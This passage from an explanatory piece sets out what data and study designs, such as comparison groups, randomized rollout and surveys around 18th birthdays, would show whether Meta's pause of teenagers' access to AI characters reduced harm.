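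The number of teenagers chatting with AI characters should have fallen to nearly zero, but that would only show that the block worked. To show whether the pause reduced harm, Meta would have to publish:

- how many teenagers used the characters in the months before the pause, by age and country, and how many hours the heaviest users spent on them;
- the share of those chats that were sexual or dangerous, from a random sample;
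- how much the same teenagers used the assistant afterwards, and how often they asked it to play a friend or partner;
- how many of them opened a second account or tried to change their birthday;
- the share of their chats with the assistant that showed signs of self-harm, before and after the pause.

Meta would also need a comparison group, because teenagers' moods change with exams and holidays whether or not they have a chatbot. It could compare teenagers who had used the characters with similar teenagers who never had:

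effect of the pause = change among former users − change among non-users

Removing access in a random order would have been better still. Meta already tested new versions of the characters on randomly chosen users. It said it would end teenagers' access over "the coming weeks," so it could have chosen at random who lost the characters first and compared them with those who still had access. No teenager would have needed to keep the characters longer than the rollout already allowed.

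Teenagers regain access to Meta's existing characters when their accounts show that they are adults, so researchers could still learn something about the effect of access by surveying people in the months before and after their 18th birthdays. Many people also leave school or home at about that age, which could affect their answers, but people who had never used the characters would provide a comparison. The surveys would have to ask about sleep, loneliness and time with friends, which Meta can't measure from chat logs. They would also have to ask about other companies' apps to identify anyone who had switched to one.
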